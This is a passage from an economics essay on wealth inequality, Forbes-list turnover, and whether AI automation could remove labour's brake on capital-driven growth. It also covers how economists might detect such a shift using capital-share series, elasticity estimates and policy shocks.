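
A random-growth model applies Gibrat's law to people, so rich and poor have the same odds of any given percentage gain or loss. *The Dynamics of Inequality* (Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues, 2016) explains that the spread of fortunes then grows forever, as it does for firm sizes, unless a stabilizing force limits it. That force could be the replacement of people who die by others with ordinary fortunes, or a floor below which nobody's wealth can fall.

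The stable result is a Pareto distribution, in which wealth at the top is equally unequal at every scale. The lower its tail index, the more concentrated the wealth. At an index of 1.5, roughly the American figure, the richest tenth of any top group owns 46 percent of that group's wealth. At 1.3, it owns 59 percent. So wealth can be extremely concentrated even in a stabilizing regime where being rich doesn't make a person's wealth grow faster.

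However, the distribution in these models changes very slowly. When death is the only stabilizing force, the distribution approaches its new shape at the death rate. If that rate is 2 percent a year, half of the adjustment takes 35 years, and the very top takes longer. The paper is mainly about incomes, but the same result applies to wealth. Top incomes in the United States have risen much faster than they could in such a model.

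Gabaix and colleagues suggest two explanations for a fast rise in the top share of wealth. Under "type dependence", some people's wealth persistently grows faster than others', whatever its current level. Under "scale dependence", growth depends on the level of wealth, and only this is feedback. A fast-rising top share is therefore evidence that people don't all have the same odds of growth, but it does not show that having more wealth makes it grow faster.

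### Do larger fortunes earn higher returns?

Norway taxes wealth, so it records what people own. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) uses Norwegian tax records to calculate yearly returns from 2005 to 2015, including returns on private businesses. Annual returns were 18 percentage points higher for people at the 90th percentile of wealth than for people at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax. Part of that gap probably exists because the cost of debt makes average returns negative at the bottom. But among people with positive wealth, returns also rose steadily with wealth, and faster at the very top.

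Some of this is type dependence. Observable characteristics, including wealth and exposure to risk, explained about a third of the variation in returns. Adding each person's lasting tendency to earn higher or lower returns raised that to a half. These lasting differences appeared even on insured bank deposits, which carry no risk, so some people are better at finding good rates. Fagereng and colleagues discuss a Swedish study by Bach, Calvet and Sodini, who argue that the rich earn more mostly because they take more risk. If so, the rich also suffer larger losses, which adds to turnover.

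The regime depends on how much a given person's return rises as that person becomes richer. If a tenfold increase in wealth raised the return by one percentage point, and owners saved the whole return, lambda would be 0.01 / 2.30, or +0.004 a year. The log gap would take 160 years to double, and modest saving from wages or spending by heirs could cancel the effect. If the return rose by five points instead, the gap would double in 32 years.

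### Old fortunes and new arrivals

A published top share covers whoever is richest each year, so its growth mixes the gains of the existing rich with the arrival of new fortunes. Suppose the three richest people in a country have $10 billion, $6 billion and $4 billion, and the country's total wealth stays constant. A year later they have $11 billion, $6 billion and $3 billion, and a newcomer with $8 billion takes second place. The top three now own $25 billion, so their share of the country's wealth has risen by a quarter, although the original three still own $20 billion between them.

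In *Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality*, Gomez (2016) separated the two effects by following the people on the Forbes list. The table shows the annual percentage growth in the very top's share of American wealth. The components don't always add up exactly because of rounding.

| Period | New fortunes displacing old ones | Gains of those already at the top | Deaths and population growth | Total growth of the top share |
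|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–1993 | 3.0 | 1.5 | -0.1 | 4.3 |
| 1994–2004 | 2.5 | 1.6 | -0.3 | 3.7 |
| 2005–2016 | 1.4 | 2.7 | -0.5 | 3.7 |
| Whole period | 2.3 | 1.9 | -0.3 | 3.9 |

Over the whole period, new fortunes contributed slightly more to the rise in top wealth shares than the gains of the existing rich. The published version of the study, *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares* (Gomez, 2023), likewise attributes half of the recent rise to people moving in and out of the top.

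The change over time is more worrying. New fortunes drove most of the growth in the top share in the first decade, while existing fortunes drove most of it in the last. The top share alone does not show this shift, because it grew at nearly the same pace throughout.

A short formula comes close to the measured effect of new fortunes:

displacement = (tail index - 1) / 2 × variance of yearly shocks to wealth

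With a tail index of 1.5 and shocks of 27 percent, this gives about 1.8 percent a year. Displacement slows when shocks get smaller or when the top is already so far ahead that few people can reach it. Gomez finds that each accounts for about half of the slowdown since the 1980s.

The table also allows a test of stability like the one based on growth by rank. Displacement, deaths and population growth together added 2.0 points a year. For the top share to hold steady, the wealth of the existing rich needed to grow 2.0 points slower than total wealth, but it grew 1.9 points faster.

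That rules out a stable distribution in those decades, but it doesn't establish feedback. A long rise in share prices would have had the same effect, because the rich own most shares. Gomez's supplement to the 2023 paper shows that the gains of the existing rich, much like stock returns, are uncorrelated from one year to the next, so one good year is little help in predicting the next. Changes in displacement are more likely to last.

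### What AI has done to the Forbes list

The 2026 Forbes list of the richest Americans has 34 newcomers, more than ten of them AI entrepreneurs, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary, *Ілон Маск знову очолив список найбагатших американців за версією Forbes* (2026). The richest of them is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with $25.5 billion, according to a Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman身家255亿美元首次进入福布斯美国富豪榜前50* (2026). The report also lists 14 other AI founders, including six from Anthropic with about $15.5 billion each. The youngest people on the Forbes list come from OpenAI, Surge AI, Anthropic and Cognition, according to Acosta Argote's *Así está el listado de los multimillonarios estadounidenses más jóvenes* (2026).

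Ordinary random growth cannot explain the fortunes of a few founders. Someone who had $10 million when Anthropic began in 2021 would have needed a 1,550-fold gain to reach $15.5 billion in about five years. If yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 27 percent, that gain is about twelve standard deviations over the period. These founders were on a different growth path from other wealthy people, an extreme form of type dependence.

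Even so, turnover was not unusually high. Newcomers made up 8.5 percent of the list, while Zheng (2021) reports that about 10 percent of members drop off in a typical year. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because some people return to the list after dropping off.

Meanwhile, the combined wealth of the list's members rose by $1.4 trillion in a year to $8 trillion, according to CultureMap Austin's *8 Austin billionaires land on Forbes' 2026 list of richest Americans* (2026). That is a 21 percent rise, though their share of American wealth rose by less, since other people's wealth was probably growing too. Twenty people own half of the $8 trillion, according to *Forbes* (2026), a report by the Russian news outlet ПРАЙМ.

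Elon Musk, already the richest, doubled his fortune to $908 billion. His gain of about $450 billion was nearly a third of the whole list's increase. AI also brought many new names to the list. Brockman, the six Anthropic founders and Brett Adcock of the robot maker Figure AI have $142 billion between them. Even if all eight were new this year and each displaced someone with $4.4 billion, the minimum for the list, they added only about $107 billion to the total, roughly a quarter of Musk's gain.

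The top may now be harder to reach. Twenty people own half of the wealth on the list, which implies a tail index of about 1.3 if that wealth follows a Pareto distribution. With shocks of 23 percent, the average for 2005 to 2016, the formula gives a displacement of only 0.8 percent a year. This estimate is rough because Musk's fortune alone is 11 percent of the total, and AI may have made the shocks larger.

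Forbes's estimates are also uncertain. When researchers compared them with the tax returns of list members who had died, the returns showed about half as much wealth. As with the compute estimates, a constant error has little effect on the trend.

### Why turnover is a poor guide

Larger shocks to wealth can raise both mobility and inequality, because they push people out of the top sooner and spread fortunes further apart. Gomez calculates that under conditions like those before 1980, a household at the top stays there for 25 years on average. With the larger shocks and faster growth at the top measured since then, the average stay falls to 20 years, even though wealth becomes more unequal.

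Turnover figures also depend on the list's cutoff. Less than a tenth of the people on the 1983 list were still there in 2017, but Zheng notes that about 20 percent of the 1982 list had family on the 2018 list. If every family had the same 10 percent chance of dropping off each year and never returned, only about 2 percent would be left after 36 years. A likely explanation is that most of the movement happens near the cutoff, where a small gain or loss is enough to put someone on the list or take them off.

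Low mobility is as ambiguous among people as among firms. If everyone earned the same return, saved the same fraction of it, and had no wages or luck, neither their ranks nor their shares of wealth would ever change.

### Would full automation make inequality grow without limit?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, economist Philip Trammell and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI would cause runaway divergence in wealth unless governments redistributed heavily. In the past, they argue, wealthy people who accumulated machines drove down the return on machines and raised the wages of the workers who ran them. If machines could do all the work, this check on inequality would fail.

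Full automation alone would not make inequality grow indefinitely. If everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks, saved the same fraction and earned the same return, income inequality would settle at a very high level. One estimate puts the Gini coefficient at perhaps 0.95, compared with 0.42 in the United States today and 0.63 in the most unequal country on record. For inequality to keep growing, some people must persistently save more or earn higher returns than others.

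A family that always saves more than others has an advantage that doesn't depend on its wealth, and its lead stops widening once an heir starts spending. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to guard against that with trusts that limit what heirs can spend. By contrast, returns that rise with wealth create feedback, which produces runaway divergence unless something offsets it. Saving from wages is one such offset today, but it would weaken under full automation because wages would be tiny compared with income from capital.

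Trammell and Patel expect a lasting gap in returns mainly because investors have unequal access to private companies. New companies often grow fastest before they list on a stock exchange, when only founders, employees and large investors can own shares. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Trammell and Patel attribute this rise mainly to the growing importance of assets such as unpublished technology, which outsiders struggle to value. Extreme inequality could reinforce the trend, because companies would have little reason to list if small investors had hardly any money to invest.

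AI companies fit this description. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and were discussing a valuation of about $1.2 trillion by September, a 41 percent rise, though new money accounts for part of any such increase. OpenAI was not planning to list that year. Anthropic's planned listing will let anyone buy its shares, but at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion, after private investors have made most of the early gains. Small investors do get some exposure through listed companies that own stakes in AI developers, as Microsoft does in OpenAI.

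Two big winners don't prove that private investors earn more on average, because many private AI companies will fail. A fair test would compare the return on all private AI investments, after fees and including failures, with the return on listed shares. It would also need to check whether small investors' access is improving. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI could help by making private companies easier to value or by pooling small savings more cheaply.

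New companies currently also create new fortunes. Most of Brockman's wealth comes from a stake of just under 3 percent in OpenAI, which he helped found. Trammell and Patel expect this source of turnover to disappear once AI systems do the work of entrepreneurs, because the founder's stake would go to whoever owns the systems. If they are right, displacement will fall toward zero while existing fortunes keep outgrowing total wealth. The Forbes data moved in that direction between 1983 and 2016, for reasons that had little to do with AI. But the founders on the 2026 list show that people can still get rich by starting companies. An early sign of the change would be founders and employees receiving a smaller fraction of new companies' shares.

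### Two replies

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 70 percent, but doubts that it would reach 100 percent. Capital can grow without limit only if the return on one more machine always covers the machine's loss of value plus the return savers require to postpone spending. Fast progress makes that harder by making last year's equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want 3 percent, the return has to stay above 33 percent forever.

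This is a good objection to the idea that labour's share must fall to zero, but it is less effective against the claim about concentration among owners. Albrecht uses the capital-labour split as a stand-in for inequality, and calls this a big assumption. If capital's share stopped at 70 percent, workers would still have wages to save from, but large investors might earn higher returns than small ones. The 30 percent figure is also for cutting-edge AI hardware, and buildings and power lines last much longer.

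Albrecht's argument makes two measurements important. One is how the net return on AI equipment changes as the stock of chips grows. This return is the rent a chip earns minus what it loses in resale value. If it falls toward the minimum that savers accept, accumulation will slow. The other is how strongly saving responds to taxes. Trammell and Patel want a progressive tax on capital, but Albrecht points out that if savers respond by investing less, workers will have fewer machines to work with and will pay for the tax through lower wages.

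In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but finds the premises implausible. They assume that humans will still own most capital, make sensible decisions about it and have their property rights respected. He argues that if AI systems could own property, the ones seeking the highest returns would end up with most of it, and inequality among humans would then be a minor problem. He also doubts that inequality matters much in itself if everyone is rich, though he agrees that large fortunes can turn into political power.

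Mowshowitz worries about AI systems owning or controlling capital, which a ranking of people would miss. The Forbes list would leave out AI systems that owned capital themselves, and it would look normal if AI systems controlled fortunes that legally belonged to humans. Detecting either change would require tracking how much capital AI systems own and how much they invest without a human approving each decision.

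Whether governments can still tax the largest fortunes is easier to measure. Tax authorities could publish the tax the richest people pay each year as a percentage of their wealth, a figure that can be used directly in the wealth-share equation. For the group that earns 7 percent on its wealth and saves 90 percent of that return, an additional yearly tax of 3.3 percent of wealth, paid entirely out of saving, would stop its share of total wealth from growing.

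## Is economic growth coming to depend on capital alone?

Trammell and Patel argue that accumulating machines acts as a brake on wealth by lowering the return on machines and raising wages. This applies to nations as well as families. In a textbook economy where capital receives 40 percent of income, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output and wages by 32 percent but cuts the return on each machine by about a third. The same diminishing returns make lambda, the feedback coefficient, negative in Barro and Sala-i-Martin's work.

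The limit that labour places on growth weakens if capital can replace labour throughout production, including in making more capital. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of this case and concludes that machines able to replicate themselves would dramatically raise growth and lower labour's share of income. Suppose $100 of machines produces $40 of output a year without any workers. If the owners reinvest $10 of that and $5 of machines wears out, the stock grows by 5 percent a year, and it would grow at the same rate if it were a thousand times larger.

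If diminishing returns disappeared entirely, this part of lambda would therefore rise to zero, but no higher. Runaway divergence requires something more, such as technology that the leader keeps to itself. But without diminishing returns to offset it, even a weak feedback of that kind would be enough.

### Cheaper capital can earn more or less

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily production swaps labour for capital. If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to capital and firms respond by using 0.5 percent more capital per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. Its effect on incomes follows from a short formula, which Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, apply to AI:

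capital's income / labour's income = constant × (wage / price of using capital)^(elasticity - 1)

If capital starts with 40 percent of income and becomes cheaper relative to labour, its share changes as follows:

| Elasticity | Capital's share after its price halves | After its price falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 29% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 17% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 1.25 | 44% | 54% |
| 1.5 | 49% | 68% |

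Firms always use more capital when it gets cheaper. With an elasticity below 1, the extra use doesn't make up for the lower price, so capital's share falls. Capital's share rises when the elasticity is above 1, because the extra use more than makes up for the lower price.

In the standard growth model, if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1 or less, the return on capital falls toward zero as capital accumulates, so capital alone cannot sustain growth. If the elasticity is above 1, the return falls only to a positive floor. Growth can then continue on capital alone, provided the floor is high enough to cover depreciation and keep people investing.

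### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; journal version 2021), William Nordhaus used this theory to look for signs that growth was about to take off. He simulated an economy with a constant workforce, an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 1.25, and capital that becomes 10 percent more productive every year. After about 70 years, growth exceeds the range of his chart. He defines a singularity as growth above 20 percent a year, which the simulated economy reaches roughly when capital's share of income passes 80 percent.

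Wages in this simulation also grow rapidly, by 200 percent a year in year 80, even though workers receive a vanishing share of income. Rising wages therefore do not prove that the brake still works.

Nordhaus applied six tests to American data. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) presents a Transformation Tracker that keeps three of them.

| Test | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's decision |
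|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous; close to 1 | Dropped; timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain |
| Rising productivity growth | Negative; only 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Kept |
| Rising capital share of income | Positive; up nearly half a point a year since 2000 | Kept |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Negative; the ratio has slowly fallen since 1960 | Dropped; automation could eventually lower the ratio |
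| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Positive, but slow | Kept |
| Productivity gains that official statistics miss | Negative; no surge in industries outside IT | Dropped for now; no regular estimates exist |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near and put it about a century away by extending the two positive trends. That date deserves little weight, because he assumed a steady pace for a process that speeds up in his own model. The absence of faster productivity growth was better evidence for his conclusion, at least for the years up to 2014.

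### How Stanford grades each series

The tracker has twelve series. Some are based on Nordhaus's tests, and the others cover output growth, real interest rates, energy use and the capital share along supply chains.

For each series, the lab fits a straight trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019 and estimates how the series normally fluctuates around it. It then simulates many paths for the years since 2019, with the same kind of fluctuations around a flat line at the trend's 2010 level. The lab re-estimates the trend in every simulation to allow for error in the original fit, and it converts shares to log odds to keep them between 0 and 100 percent.

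Finally, it compares the average of the actual series over the past year with the same average in the simulations. An actual average at or above the 95th percentile of the simulated averages counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one from the 80th up to the 95th counts as mild evidence. An average at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

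| Reading on 1 July 2026 | Series |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share of income; software and R&D as a share of private fixed assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; total factor productivity growth; labour productivity growth; primary energy use; network-adjusted capital share in electronics; highest network-adjusted capital share of any sector |
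| Contradictory | None |

The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation. Even if nothing had changed since 2010, two or three of the twelve series would probably get a mild or strong rating by chance. Six got such a rating, but they overlap, so they aren't six separate pieces of evidence.

Because the comparison is with a flat line, a series can get a strong rating just by continuing an old trend. Suppose the capital share was 40 percent in 2010 and kept rising by half a point a year, as it had before. It would reach 48 percent in 2026, and if normal fluctuations were about 2 points, that would be far above nearly all the simulated paths, even though the trend had not changed. The lab chose this method deliberately, so that a long trend counts as evidence if it persists. In its notes, the lab describes both of the series with strong ratings as continuing their historical upward trends.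 These ratings are therefore consistent with a slow transformation that began before modern AI, but they are not evidence that AI has sped it up.

Interest rates are also an awkward test because predictions disagree about which way they would move. The lab expects them to rise as growth takes off, since capital would earn more and people who expected to be richer would save less, while Nordhaus expected them to fall to zero.

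### Can machines make machines?

The network-adjusted capital share comes closest to measuring the brake itself. It is the part of a dollar spent on a good that ends up as income for capital, counting the seller and all its suppliers:

network-adjusted share = (seller's capital income + each supplier's sales to the seller × that supplier's network-adjusted share) / price

Suppose a robot sells for $1,000. Its maker pays $200 in wages, keeps $300 as capital income and spends $500 on parts from suppliers whose network-adjusted capital share is 40 percent. Capital receives $300 from the maker and $200 from the suppliers, so the robot's network-adjusted share is 50 percent. The maker's plain capital share is 60 percent, because it keeps $300 of the $500 of value it adds. If the maker automated its factory completely, its plain share would rise to 100 percent, but the robot's network-adjusted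 share would reach only 70 percent, because people would still be making the parts.

A capital share of 100 percent means that nobody anywhere in the supply chain earns a wage. If that were true of robots, chips, power plants and the buildings that house them, machines could reproduce without human labour, and the supply of workers would no longer limit growth.

The loop is complete only when capital's share is near 100 percent in every industry that makes the necessary capital. Property rental could get close to 100 percent because it employs few people, but apartments don't produce more apartments. Standard tables of what industries buy from one another treat machines as investment, not as supplies, so a share calculated from them would miss the workers who built the robot factory.

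The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds that the network-adjusted capital share in electronics is flat or falling slightly. The highest network-adjusted share in any sector is also flat, and below its peak from earlier in the century. The plain capital share can rise because profits grow or because spending moves to industries with few workers. If it were rising because machines had begun to make machines, electronics would be one of the first places to look for a change in the network-adjusted share. A self-replicating loop could also start in a few industries while the national capital share was still moderate, so the network-adjusted share could give an earlier warning.

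### AI capital is cheaper, but does it earn more?

Another test, based on the elasticity formula, is to compare the price of AI capital with its share of income. If the price falls and the share rises, the elasticity is probably above 1. If both fall, the elasticity is probably below 1.

The price of using AI models is falling. Bontadini and colleagues collected launch prices for 21 models released between March 2023 and March 2026. The average of the input and output prices fell from $45 per million tokens for GPT-4 to $21 for the latest model, with a fitted trend of a 24.5 percent fall a year. After adjusting for capability, they estimate a fall of 38.5 percent a year, with a 95 percent range from 14 to 56 percent.

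The 38.5 percent is only a rough guide because it comes from dividing each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it depends on the index's arbitrary zero point.

Hardware prices are easier to adjust for quality. *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, compares AI chips by performance, memory and power. It finds that quality-adjusted prices fell by 97 percent between 2013 and 2024, or about 27 percent a year.

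The evidence on income is mixed. In American business, the share of income earned by software, including research on software and AI, has risen sharply since 2017. But Bontadini and colleagues find that much of the rise in digital capital's share happened in the industries that produce software, which make up only about 6 percent of the nonfarm business economy. Elsewhere the share rose modestly.

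Cloud computing accounts for part of that contrast. If a bank buys servers, the income they generate counts as the bank's capital income. If it rents the same computing power from Amazon, the rent counts as a purchase from a supplier, and the capital income counts as Amazon's. When Bontadini and colleagues add cloud payments back, digital capital's share outside the software industry is noticeably higher. But they can't separate AI from other cloud services.

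Most direct estimates put the elasticity of substitution below 1. Using data on nine industries in twelve countries from 1998 to 2019, Bontadini and colleagues estimate it at 0.54 between capital and labour and 0.39 between software and everything else. When they simulate computer, communications and software prices falling by 10 percent a year, the share of income going to these assets drops to zero within 30 years and labour's share rises.

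Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.89 between AI capital and the combination of skilled workers and equipment. At that value, halving the price of AI capital would reduce its income relative to that of skilled workers and equipment by about 7 percent. The elasticity is so close to 1 that a modest change in the technology could push it past that point, and cheaper AI capital would then increase its relative income.

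These estimates suggest that the brake has been working. But the international data end before modern AI, and cloud accounting biases such estimates downward. The estimates also can't capture what happens if AI becomes able to do tasks that software never could.

### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) explain why cheap computing has not taken over the economy. They model production as a set of tasks that all have to be done. Machines can fully replace people at a given task, but more of one task is a poor substitute for another, so the slowest tasks hold back total output. They call these tasks weak links and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3.

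Their best evidence is that computers' share of income in American business has fallen from 4.3 to 3.0 percent since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. An elasticity below 1 predicts this decline.

Weak links also limit what a partial takeover by AI could achieve. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share *s* of income, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

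(1 / (1 - *s*))^(elasticity / (1 - elasticity))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, making software infinitely productive would raise output by less than 1 percent. Making all cognitive labour, about a third of the economy, infinitely productive would raise output by less than 20 percent at that elasticity, but would more than triple output at an elasticity of 0.75. These estimates assume that the replaced workers remain idle. Output would rise more if they moved to the remaining tasks.

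In this model, capital's share of income falls when machines improve at tasks that are already automated, because the output of those tasks becomes cheap, and rises when new tasks are automated. If automation had stopped in 1950 while machines kept improving, capital's share would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, instead of reaching 42 percent. A rising share can therefore mean that automation is spreading to new tasks faster than the old ones are getting cheaper.

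Capital's share in the long run depends on how many tasks people must still do. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, capital's share eventually falls to zero, even though machines do the other 97 percent. If machines can do every task, capital's share rises to 100 percent. In a case between these two, where the fraction of tasks done by people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, capital's share stays near 36 percent.

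Much of this relies on fragile estimates of what fraction of tasks was automated in each year, which Jones and Tonetti obtained from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. Those estimates imply that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If automation was actually half as fast, that minimum drops to 0.1 percentage points.

They also disagree with others about how quickly growth will accelerate. In their model, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues past patterns, but becomes explosive around 2060 if the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth in the fast scenario reaches 13 percent by 2040, but argues that actual growth will be at least 30 percent by then because automation will happen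 sooner. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only once AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. If so, ordinary growth today is compatible with both views.

### What else could move these series

Taken at face value, the rise in the American capital share from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023 would make income gaps close slightly more slowly. In Barro and Sala-i-Martin's formula, it lengthens the half-life of a gap from 5.2 to 6.8 years.

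But the capital share usually includes all income that isn't pay, so market power raises it too. Suppose a firm has $100 left from sales after paying its suppliers and spends $60 of it on wages, which leaves a capital share of 40 percent. If the firm gains enough market power to raise prices and take in another $10 without losing customers, its capital share rises to about 45 percent, even though it needs its workers as much as before.

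Nordhaus notes that the usual figures for the capital share include depreciation, income from housing and some income that is really pay for work. Depreciation is a particular problem with AI, because chips lose value much faster than buildings. A company that switches from long-lived to short-lived equipment needs more income to replace what wears out, which raises the capital share without making the owners richer. A share calculated after depreciation would avoid this. Cloud computing mostly moves capital income between industries, but it can also inflate the national share if cloud companies earn monopoly profits.

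| Series | How well it measures the brake | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Network-adjusted capital share in industries that make machines | Best of the published series | High profits, for example on scarce chips |
| AI capital's income share outside the software industry, set against its price | Well, if the data include cloud payments | Suppliers' market power |
| Elasticity of substitution | Directly, but only for past technology | Errors in measured prices |
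| Plain capital share | Partly | Market power, depreciation, housing |
| Output and productivity growth | Indirectly, and probably late | Recoveries and unrelated inventions |
| Real interest rates | Poorly; experts disagree on the direction | Government borrowing |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Poorly; firms can buy more computers while still needing workers | An investment boom that later fades |
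| Electricity generation | Poorly | Electric cars, hot summers |

The table does not include the price of AI capital because we cannot tell what a falling price implies for the brake without comparing it with income.

Counting hours of work instead of dollars would remove the effect of market power, such as high profits on chips. Researchers could estimate how many hours people work throughout the supply chain to produce a robot or a megawatt of data center capacity, including the hours spent building the factories and machines used. If that number fell steadily toward zero for every kind of capital that AI needs, labour would be ceasing to limit growth, regardless of capital's share of income.

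## How soon could a shift to runaway divergence be detected?

Suppose a lead has settled at twofold, with an outside advantage of 0.14 a year and a lambda of -0.2. If lambda jumped to +0.2, the lead would reach about 2.7-fold within a year. Anyone tracking it would notice the growth but wouldn't know the cause, because a larger outside advantage could have the same effect. Telling the two apart would probably take many years of readings, or a chance event that happened to separate them.

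### Estimating lambda from a series of gaps

The obvious method is to record the gap every quarter and fit a line to the changes:

change in gap = constant + slope × gap at the start of the quarter + shock

The constant estimates the outside advantage, and the slope estimates lambda per quarter. Adding 1 to the slope gives the persistence, the fraction of a disturbance that remains a quarter later. At a persistence of 0.95, a disturbance shrinks by half in 13.5 quarters. If the persistence is above 1, disturbances grow each quarter and the gap runs away.

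In a short series, this method finds too much catch-up. The fitted line compares each reading with the average of the series, and a short series can't stay above its own average for long. Lower readings therefore tend to follow high ones, even if nothing is pulling the gap back. A standard approximation for the size of the error is

average estimate = true persistence - (1 + 3 × true persistence) / number of readings

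When the true persistence is 0.95, estimates from 12 quarterly readings average about 0.63. A half-life of more than three years then appears to be less than five months.

| Readings | Average estimate of persistence | Apparent half-life (true value 13.5 quarters) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 quarterly, over 3 years | 0.63 a quarter | 1.5 quarters |
| 36 monthly, over 3 years | 0.87 a month | 1.7 quarters |
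| 40 quarterly, over 10 years | 0.85 a quarter | 4.4 quarters |
| 100 quarterly, over 25 years | 0.91 a quarter | 7.5 quarters |

Taking readings more often barely helps, because what matters is how many years they cover.

The error makes the gap look more stable than it is, and *Estimation Bias in the First-Order Autoregressive Model and Its Impact on Predictions* (2009) notes that it is especially large near the boundary between stable and unstable series. Even if the gap had no tendency to shrink, so that persistence was exactly 1, twelve readings would give an average estimate of about two-thirds or less. Random measurement error also lowers the estimate.

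Estimates of the reinvestment response, mu, can have a related bias. If good news raises a company's revenue and its chip orders in the same quarter, a regression of compute growth on the earlier revenue gap will tend to underestimate mu. *Predictive Regressions* (Amihud and Hurvich, 2002) offers a correction for cases like this, where a slow-moving quantity predicts another and the same news affects both.

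Statisticians can add the expected error back to the estimate. Müller, Specht and colleagues discuss both traditional and machine-learning corrections in *Bias Correction and Machine Learning in AR(1) Estimation*. These corrections fix the average, but any single estimate remains uncertain. For example, an estimate of 0.63 from 12 readings becomes 0.95, with a 95 percent range of very roughly 0.4 to 1.5, which includes both very fast catch-up and explosive growth. The estimate improves once a runaway gap has grown far beyond its usual fluctuations, but waiting for that makes the warning late.

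### A growing outside advantage looks the same

A second problem is that even perfect data on the gap may not show whether it is widening because of its own size or because of an outside advantage. Suppose two pairs of firms both start with a log gap of 0.5. In the first pair, lambda is +0.2 and there is no outside advantage, so the gap widens by 0.100 in the first year, 0.120 in the second and 0.144 in the third. In the second pair, lambda is zero, but the leader gets a subsidy that widens the gap by 0.100 in the first year and grows by 20 percent a year, so the gap widens by the same amounts.

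A regression would give a lambda of +0.2 for both pairs, however long the series. Yet cancelling the subsidy would stop the second gap from widening, while the first pair has no subsidy. An analyst could subtract the effect of outside advantages before fitting the line, but only after identifying and measuring all of them.

### Using shocks as tests

A better approach is to wait for an unrelated event to change the gap, then see whether the effect fades or grows. Suppose a fire at a chip factory sets the follower back and adds 0.2 to the log gap. After two years, that addition shrinks to 0.09 if lambda is -0.4, or grows to 0.30 if lambda is +0.2. The outside advantage doesn't affect this comparison, because the leader would have had it with or without the fire.

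The shock has to be big enough to stand out, and it must not change how quickly rivals copy or invest. The analyst also needs a good estimate of what would have happened without the shock, usually from similar firms it did not affect.

The American government caused such a shock on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said that to comply it had to disable both models for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Moon reported that access would return on 1 July (*US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026).

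Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension with a control group of 8,908 who used the weaker Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Fable 5's share of the first group's Claude-assisted code changes fell from 82 percent to 1 percent, and recovered to only 27 percent in the two weeks after access returned.

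This is weak evidence that a lost lead in use stays lost, because Hua chose these developers for having tried the model in its launch week, so 82 percent was probably a temporary peak. The data also identify models by a line that Claude adds to its work, so they can't show whether anyone switched to a rival.

Hua's main finding, on productivity, is that the share of code changes developers merged into their projects within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (95 percent range -1.4 to +4.3). If better models don't help people finish more work, a lead in capability adds less to the technology gap in Sytsma's model than test scores suggest. However, more than 90 percent of changes were merged anyway, almost all by the developers who wrote them, so this measure had little room to improve. Nineteen days is also too short to learn anything about lambda_x, because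 the next generation of models takes months to build.

A surprise open-weight release can also be a shock, because it gives every follower a better model on the same day. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares the R1 release with that of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent after R1 and 5 percent after Kimi K3. Zhipu AI (Z.ai), a Chinese rival of Kimi K3's developer, had the largest fall after Kimi K3, at 35 percent, while futures tied to Anthropic's value fell only 2 percent. Investors may have expected the release to hurt other followers more than the leaders. But company earnings and a renewed war scare also moved prices during those days, and Taboga does not treat the falls as effects of the releases.

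Taboga's usage figures come closer to measuring how the gap changed. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, closed models from the four leading American developers had 64 percent of traffic in the week of R1's release and 62 percent a year later. Their share had fallen to 23 percent by the week after Kimi K3's release. Most of the fall therefore came more than a year after R1's release, too late to count as a response to it, and probably too early to count as a response to Kimi K3.

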